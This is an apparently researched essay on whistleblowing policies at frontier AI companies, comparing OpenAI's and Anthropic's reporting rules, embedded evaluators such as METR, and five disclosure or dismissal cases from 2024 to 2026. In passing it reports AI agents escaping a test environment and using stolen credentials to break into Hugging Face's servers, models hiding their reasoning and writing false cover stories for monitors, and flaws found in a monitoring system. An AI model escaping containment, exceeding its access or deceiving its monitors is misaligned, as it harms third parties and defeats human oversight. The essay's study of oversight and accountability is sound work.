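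METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question of this kind. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who held METR's view in August and lost the argument could not fairly have concluded from the loss alone that the internal process had failed.

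Many concerns combine a fact with a judgement, and it helps to separate them. That a company skipped a test it had promised to run is a fact. A board can't dispose of it by disagreeing, and if the records show that nobody ran the test, a reply that denies it is a failure. That the remaining risk is too high is a judgement, and there the useful questions are about how the company handled the concern:

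- Did the people who decided see the evidence that worried the employee?
- Did they answer her main argument, and not an easier one?
- Did they decide without a personal stake in the answer, such as a bonus tied to the launch?
- Did they give reasons that she could check?
- Did they carry out whatever they promised her?

A "no" to any of these questions is evidence that the process failed, even if the company calls the result a disagreement. If every answer is "yes", the process worked, even if the committee is mistaken. This approach will block some true warnings. A company could add an exception for decisions that no informed person could defend. Leaving a powerful model's weights on an unprotected server might qualify, but few judgements about loss of control would, given the state of the science that Cotra describes.

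The biologist would have another option if the company had also accepted the third principle. Saunders reads that principle as letting staff tell the public about a concern, including confidential facts that aren't trade secrets, even when the company's processes work. Such a company would have to distinguish failure from disagreement only for trade secrets, while one that accepted the fourth principle alone would have to do so for every confidential fact, including the existence of the committee's decision.

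Someone also has to decide which of the two has happened. The company is a poor choice because it would be judging its own conduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. Letting the employee decide is quick, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear of giving staff "carte blanche to release trade secrets". Saunders wants companies not to punish anyone who publicly claims that a process has failed. Companies could protect employees who make that claim without treating their opinion as final. A court would be impartial, but it would usually rule after publication, and the employee needs to know beforehand.

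An outside body with technical staff could rule in time on whether an internal process has failed. Saunders imagines an independent organisation credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on some issue. It could announce a failed process in the same way. AIWI already runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information, though it does not issue rulings.

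Nobody needs to rule on whether the company missed a deadline, because that is a matter of record. Most disputes arise when the company has answered and the employee considers the answer inadequate. Someone outside the company should review these cases before the employee goes public, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI's policy dates from 12 January 2026. Anthropic's main published promises are in two documents, both of which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December. One is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, whose current version took effect in July. The other is a policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, which staff received in February. Anthropic (2026) published it in March, noting that it expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally about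 possible violations. The table compares OpenAI's policy with the commitments in the RSP.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, third parties or society | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Recipients | For misconduct, a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance and others. For escalated safety concerns, Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
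| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes |
| Investigation | For misconduct, fact-finding and interviews. For safety concerns, a review that is "not considered a formal investigation" | Investigation of every report, a written record, and corrective action if the report proves true |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, a target of two business days to acknowledge and normally 30 days for an update. For safety concerns, none | "Promptly" |
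| Reports to the board | Where Compliance considers it appropriate | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any proven report that involves a material safety risk |

An employee who reported a lawful but dangerous model would have trouble showing that internal processes had failed at either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI sets no deadline after which a lack of response counts as failure. Her case there would be stronger if she could show an intentional breach of the company's safety policies, which OpenAI treats as misconduct. At Anthropic, she would have to argue about what "promptly" means in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

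OpenAI accepts a wider range of concerns than Anthropic does, including gaps in launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities. An Anthropic employee who thinks the RSP itself permits something reckless cannot report that as noncompliance, although Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says staff also have a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. But Anthropic's board hears about every noncompliance report, whereas a safety concern at OpenAI may never reach the directors.

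Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the company's risk assessments with the chief executive, and also receives complaints that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must now be a board member. In December 2025, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An executive who also sits on the board would satisfy the new wording, even though it looks stricter.

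AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, with the basic structure of the internal channel that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. But AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied employee to appeal or to go straight to the board's safety committee. An appeal would help show whether the company had failed the biologist or only disagreed with her. AIWI also warns that employees may be unable to enforce the promises in such policies in court, because standard at-will terms usually preserve the company's discretion.

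OpenAI's wording on outside reporting is generous. The company tells staff that "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and that "you do not need to notify OpenAI in advance", and it promises to protect people who report in good faith from retaliation. It uses "outside authority" to mean government bodies, including Congress. Staff can, for example, use the California Attorney General's hotline to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues" as well as violations of law.

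OpenAI treats the press differently. Its examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", so an employee who describes a confidential safety meeting to a reporter without permission risks a misconduct case. This largely settles a question that OpenAI's January announcement left open.

Under its February policy, Anthropic protects staff who report legal violations to the authorities and asks staff not to reveal trade secrets. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This promise largely satisfies the open letter's first principle, but it does not allow anyone to publish confidential information.

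OpenAI already lists several forms of process failure in an appendix for its staff in the European Union. The appendix explains that the law may protect a disclosure to the media in any of these circumstances:

- An earlier report brought no appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- The employee reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.
- The employee reasonably believes that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or to the concealment of evidence.

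OpenAI is describing European law there, and it makes no equivalent promise to its American staff. No frontier developer has publicly adopted the fourth principle.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because none of the three had published its whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also looked for public policies for its November 2025 index and found none for several companies (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). The Chinese company Alibaba had at least published a code of ethics that directs staff to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation.

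The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It asked whether their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, as is the case with many of the warnings at issue. Some companies answered that their whistleblowing staff can open investigations, even of senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders can't verify these answers if the company hasn't published its policy.

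AIWI's *AI Companies* grades six developers on openness alone. All six acknowledge having a policy, but only OpenAI had published one when AIWI compiled its table. None released results, such as how many reports it received or how many of the employees who made reports later left. AIWI argues that publishing a policy would not harm a company, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked in the bottom three. That ranking covers Google as a whole, so Google DeepMind's arrangements could be better or worse.

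Even a well-designed process does little for staff who don't know about it or don't trust it. The evidence on this is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share didn't know about or didn't understand their company's reporting system, but it gives no percentages. In its anonymous survey, one person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on internal reporting. AIWI supports whistleblowers, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to talk to it, so these answers are better evidence that distrust exists than of how common it is.

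AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who reported internally first. But about three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had also reported internally first, so internal reporters would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. Moreover, an employer can't retaliate over a confidential SEC report it doesn't know about. Internal reporting may also do some good. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which firms with more reports tended to face fewer fines and lawsuits.

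### Regulators and embedded evaluators

The process that the signatories would accept as adequate also lets employees take concerns to regulators and an independent organisation. An employee whose company ignored her concern still has a process to use if either body can hear the concern and get it addressed.

OpenAI and Anthropic let staff take concerns to the authorities. But an official who lacks technical knowledge, or has no power over a lawful project, can do little with a report. Saunders wanted an independent organisation to monitor concerns in these cases.

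METR has been a candidate for that role at Anthropic since October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It reasoned that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators should see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

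Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic did not use that power, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

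An early test of the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was entitled to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore got METR's conclusions and a description of the missing evidence, which is close to what Saunders wanted from his independent organisation.

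Besides METR, Anthropic works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early talks with several other evaluators, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand a frontier developer's systems about as well as the developer does.

Critics doubt that outside evaluators can hold a company to account when they work at its invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

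Gyges was writing in September, before the team moved in. METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. It relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The objection about authority is harder to answer. If Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, METR's position is least secure when it has something damaging to report.

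An employee would also need to know whether she may take a concern to the evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and code names for unreleased models. Its team could check her account against documents that no journalist would see. But METR would be an outside recipient in the open letter's sense only if staff could reach it anonymously and the company promised not to punish them. Anthropic's February policy protects reports of legal violations to the authorities, and METR isn't an authority. Even if METR took up her concern, the company could redact the evidence she brought, and the public would have to trust METR's conclusion.

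## Disclosures and dismissals at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

An employee would need the fourth principle only if she had tried the available processes, seen them fail, and then given confidential information to the public. Five episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 had some of those elements. Most of the people involved did something the principle doesn't cover, although several have been called whistleblowers in headlines.

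### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder, summarising a report in The Information, said the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which researched how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. He was also an ally of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn. Company politics could therefore partly explain the dismissals.

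Aschenbrenner told his side in an interview that June, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz examined it in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak and sent it to board members. OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing him was that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers about six months earlier. But Aschenbrenner said the company also told him that the security memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him.

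If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for telling its own directors about a danger. Mowshowitz drew this conclusion in June and noted that he had seen no denial. OpenAI denied it the following month, saying that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Outsiders have only these two accounts to judge from.

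The memo stayed inside the company, and Aschenbrenner shared the other document only with a few researchers whose comments he wanted. He says that when he asked what in that document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. That line is confidential, but a competitor could do very little with it.

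The fourth principle would not have covered him, because he had not gone public and was not reacting to a failed process when he shared the document. He needed protection for reporting to the board, which is much less controversial than protection for public disclosure. His dismissal helped prompt the open letter.

### Two warnings about monitoring, 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. A swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get in, looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Ten weeks later, the public learned that two employees had anticipated a similar incident.

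The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that the two had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report to it.

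The newspaper says the executives ignored the warnings, although by its own account they replied. Such a reply is still a process failure, because it gives a reason for hurrying without addressing the danger. If the executives had answered that the monitoring was adequate and explained why, the employees would have been in the position of the biologist who loses an argument. The newspaper may have seen only some of the emails, and others may contain such an explanation.

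Whether a company monitors its models during tests is plainly risk-related. The information was confidential but hardly a trade secret, since no competitor could build anything with it. If the two employees had gone to a reporter in the spring, they would have had a good claim to protection under the open letter's fourth principle. OpenAI could have objected that they had gone only to executives and should have tried the compliance team or the board. But the letter does not ask staff to try an inadequate process first, and OpenAI's process fell short of the letter's standard.

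But whoever gave the emails to the newspaper needed protection most. That may have been one of the two employees, or a colleague who came across the exchange after the attack. The signatories wrote that the permission applies once "other processes have failed", but did not say whether the person who goes public must be the one who used those processes. A colleague who passes on somebody else's ignored warning hasn't used any process herself, but the process has still failed, and she may have better evidence of that than the person who gave the warning, because she can see how the matter ended.

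Publication came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and it is impossible to say whether an article in the spring would have prevented it. Under public pressure, executives might have added monitoring before the next round of tests, or they might have issued a denial that no outsider could check. OpenAI is not known to have punished either employee.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

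On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

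As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. His argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. In his view, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and private companies should not make this decision alone.

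Coxon also did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before his equity would have vested, so he received none of it. Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned, whereas Coxon lost his by leaving early, without any action by Anthropic. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, and his warning could only lower its value. These facts make a financial motive unlikely, though they do not show that his forecast is correct.

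Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make it reliably do what people intend. Outsiders arguably learned more about the state of Anthropic's work from Hubinger, who was staying, than from Coxon, who was leaving. The Associated Press counted two current Anthropic employees who publicly backed Coxon. Anthropic is not known to have disciplined anyone for this, which fits its promise not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns. The company's leaders say similar things, which may also help explain the lack of discipline.

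Coxon's case falls under the first principle. He gave an opinion and described beliefs common among his colleagues, but he published no confidential document, test result or decision. No internal process had failed in the relevant sense either, because no hotline at Anthropic could have dealt with a complaint about competition between several companies and countries. The reaction came from politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

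### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was their technical contact. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. He was also trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning understandable, so that people could still monitor it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the researchers, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies used it in an open letter that July.

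OpenAI was already under pressure over its dealings with outside investigators. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures. That summer, METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting its live systems, but METR had not checked this.

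OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Eight days later, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It called the matter a breach of trust and denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

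OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was or what any of the three did with it, which makes its account hard to assess. But employers have ordinary reasons to say little about a dismissal. They may expect a lawsuit, and describing leaked information would disclose it further.

The three researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, which they also posted online. They were responding to "various versions of events circulating" among staff, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about how hard it is to monitor GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, and denied any impropriety in their contacts with METR. They believed they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, and they said Balesni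 had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Much of the letter is about OpenAI's future conduct. The researchers urged the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and to let its safety staff continue talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

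Each of them also described the reasons OpenAI had given, and the reasons were not the same:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denied ever having shared any.
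- **Wang** said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and its IT department had not removed it when she asked.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, adds that Wang says she accidentally opened one of the executive's emails and reported it within minutes.

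Later second-hand reports gave more detail about the suspected leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the three had passed model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, which would mean the information included trade secrets. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI regarded Signal as an unapproved channel but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

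Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three at about the same time, and that their work had brought at least Korbak and Balesni into contact with outside safety researchers. Both also say they want outside evaluation and models that people can monitor. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules, whether anything they shared was secret, and whether the rules were OpenAI's real reason for dismissing them. Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual". METR, which might know what it received, declined to comment.

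Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to METR can still break company rules by what they share or which app they use. A company can also enforce a real rule mainly against employees it wants to leave. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what they contained. Many people who care about privacy use disappearing messages by habit, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. Wang's account fits OpenAI's statement that the case was about more than an outside evaluator. But if she is right about what happened, opening one email by mistake and reporting it at once is weak grounds for firing someone. Written reasons, even confidential ones, would have given an outside body something to assess.

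As far as is publicly known, OpenAI suspects the three of sharing information with outside safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays first reports that the recipient was "a third-party AI safety organization". OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of giving anything to the press, so the fourth principle would not have helped them. The second principle comes closer because it covers contact with an independent organisation, but it is about raising concerns, and the researchers say they were doing their ordinary work. After their dismissal, they publicly described private conversations with managers, but they did so to defend themselves and their colleagues, not to reveal a danger that OpenAI had refused to deal with.

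Koch and his co-authors stress that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. One of the accord's commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive, since an investigation of three employees would probably have begun before the signing.

The researchers' fear for METR has not come true so far. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR and three other evaluators. On 31 October Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. None of the three researchers appears to have sued by early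 December, and no regulator has announced an inquiry into the dismissals.

### The Axios sources, November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources said that these models were far stronger than anything on sale and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones.

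The headline's claim that the models are too powerful "to ever release" goes further than the article. Some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Axios had enough sources that it probably wasn't relying on one person with a grudge. But some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and readers can't tell which claims came from people who had seen the tests.

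Both companies responded to the substance of the article. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither is known to have punished anyone over the article, though either company would first have to identify the sources.

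This is the clearest case of insiders giving confidential, risk-related information to the press. They seem to have been careful, since the article describes what the models do but contains nothing that would help anyone build or steal one. The information was still commercially sensitive. Competitors would want to know that both companies had made recent breakthroughs, and investors would care whether Anthropic, by then listed on Nasdaq, could ever sell its best models.

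It is much less clear that any process had failed. The article describes arguments that were still going on, and employees can hardly say that nobody would listen before an argument is settled. Several sources did say that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The fourth principle might cover a source who had reported a specific danger and received no adequate answer, but not one who had said nothing at work and simply wanted the public to know. A company would have to judge each source separately, and could do so only for people who were willing to identify themselves or whom it had caught.

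### How many of the cases fit

One of the five cases, the ignored warnings about monitoring, is a reasonably clear example of confidential information reaching the public after an internal process failed, though the person who went to the press may not have been the one whose warnings were ignored. The Axios report may contain further examples, but nothing published so far confirms that.

In the two cases where people lost their jobs, OpenAI objected that information had gone to outside experts. A company could therefore adopt the fourth principle and still dismiss a researcher for messaging an evaluator on an unapproved app. If Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are right, protecting contact with evaluators would have helped them more than permission to speak to newspapers. Coxon needed only the freedom to criticise, which Anthropic had already promised.

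None of the five cases involves an employee who, under their own name, gave the public confidential information about a risk after the company had failed to deal with it. Such situations may be rare, or they may be common and fear of punishment keeps employees quiet or anonymous, as the signatories of the open letter would predict. Five cases can't settle which explanation is right, particularly since an employee who stays silent leaves no case to examine.

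| Case | Information | Recipient | Internal steps first | Company's response | What followed | Covered by the fourth principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security memo; safety document | Board; outside researchers | Memo to the board | Dismissed him for a leak | Helped prompt the open letter | No |
| Ignored warnings, 2026 | Poor monitoring of models in tests | The press, after the attack | Emails to executives | Put the release schedule first | Public learned of the warnings | Probably, if it extends to whoever passed on the emails |
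| Coxon, 2026 | Opinions; colleagues' beliefs | The public | None known | No known punishment | Senator promised legislation | No, the first principle is enough |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Disputed | Reportedly outside safety researchers | Not applicable, on their account | Dismissed them for mishandling information | Letter from 20 House Democrats; METR's work continued | No |
| Axios sources, 2026 | Dangers of unreleased models | The press | Internal debate, still going on | Answered the substance | No known change | Only for sources whose own concerns had gone unanswered |

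## The case for permitting public disclosure

The argument for the open letter's fourth principle depends on five claims, some of which the signatories left implicit:

1. Employees know about risks that outsiders cannot see.
2. Companies have reasons to keep that knowledge to themselves.
3. Internal processes and regulators sometimes fail to act on it.
4. When they fail, publicity can bring about a correction.
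5. Permitting publicity in those cases does more good than harm, on average.

In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue that AI staff know things the government does not and need somewhere to turn when a company fails to respond. They would still prohibit public disclosure of trade secrets, so a person can accept most of the argument for permitting public disclosure and reject its conclusion.

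### What insiders can see

Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Wilson and colleagues give some reasons why insiders know so much more than outsiders in AI. The technology changes quickly, even its makers don't fully understand how a model works, and government agencies employ few people who could evaluate one. Some dangers also appear before a model's release, while only the company's staff are using it, so outside researchers who test public models couldn't examine it at that stage.

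Corporate fraud offers a rough comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of the cases to light and the media 13%. Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to look for fraud, accounted for 10% and 7%. Most of the cases came to light without employees, so outsiders can sometimes discover what a company is hiding. This is probably harder with AI safety, because analysts can check published accounts against other figures, but a safety test that a company never ran leaves no trace outside the company.

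Embedded evaluators are the strongest objection to the first claim. METR's team inside Anthropic can see a good deal, but six people cannot read everything a large company writes, and they may not know which meeting or missing test to ask about. An employee who was in the meeting knows to bring it up. This is a reason to let employees talk to the evaluators. It supports public disclosure only where no evaluator has access or the company redacts what the evaluator finds.

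### Why companies hold information back

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that special corporate structures, such as a board with a public mission, can overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. The argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and the letter contains no such accusation. Even an executive who sincerely thinks a risk is small has a reason to keep quiet about it, since the news might alarm customers for what she considers no good reason.

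Some companies resist disclosure even when it would reveal no technology. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. He declined to name the company, and a single letter is little evidence about the industry.

Companies have the strongest incentive to admit a danger when somebody else is likely to reveal it anyway. They can reply that openness is good for business, because customers want safe products and a company caught hiding a danger will suffer more than one that admits it early. Frontier developers do publish embarrassing material. OpenAI, for example, announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face could have announced this too. Only people inside OpenAI could have revealed that two employees had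 warned executives about monitoring.

### When nobody acts on a warning

The third claim, that internal processes *sometimes* fail, is easy to accept. A more useful question is whether they fail often enough to justify a remedy as drastic as publicity, and some of the best evidence about internal reporting is encouraging. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the study that AIWI cites, linked more internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits, and to smaller amounts paid by firms. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch based it on records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms.

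A company can improve its hotline and also permit public disclosure, and if the hotline is excellent, the company would seldom have to honour the permission. An opponent of the fourth principle could reasonably conclude from Stubben and Welch's findings that companies should only improve their hotlines. But Stubben and Welch found a correlation, and a well-run firm may both encourage reports and break fewer laws without the first causing the second. Fines and lawsuits, their measures of success, also miss the problem that worries AI staff most, because a lawful but dangerous project produces no fine, and produces a lawsuit only after it has hurt someone.

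Regulators can fail because they have no power to act. Bullock and Arnold describe an imaginary company, under pressure from competitors, whose internal tests show that its new model can be manipulated into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. They consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. An official who received a confidential report might agree that the model was dangerous and still have no authority to stop the release.

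Legal remedies for retaliation can also be slow. John Barnett, a whistleblower at Boeing, filed a complaint that led the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency, to investigate whether Boeing had retaliated against him. According to Wilson and colleagues, the investigation took nearly four years, and another three passed before Barnett gave a deposition, during which he died. The case shows that an employee who relies on the law to restore her job may wait for most of a decade, though it doesn't show that aviation regulators were slow to deal with the safety problems themselves. A company's promise not to retaliate could help her immediately.

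Some AI employees think official channels would be too weak. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one respondent wrote that for urgent and significant concerns "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach", but would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. Another knew of no government channel and thought using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. These are a few selected quotations and may not be typical.

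### Whether publicity leads to a correction

Publicity clearly led OpenAI to withdraw terms from its exit agreements. Wilson and colleagues credit the open letter, but OpenAI had withdrawn the terms before the letter appeared, so the credit belongs to Kokotajlo and Vox. This was also an easy case for publicity, because OpenAI could fix the problem by sending emails. Delaying a flagship model costs far more, and a company facing that choice might prefer to accept a week of bad press.

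Publicity can also bring out other witnesses. Ten more employees publicly disclosed their concerns after the death of Joshua Dean, another Boeing whistleblower. Wilson and colleagues argue that each had seen hazards without knowing about the others, and that this let Boeing dismiss them one at a time. A regulator that received all the complaints in confidence could also have put them together, perhaps more carefully than the newspapers did. But employees who think they are alone may never complain to a regulator, and they wouldn't learn about each other from confidential reports.

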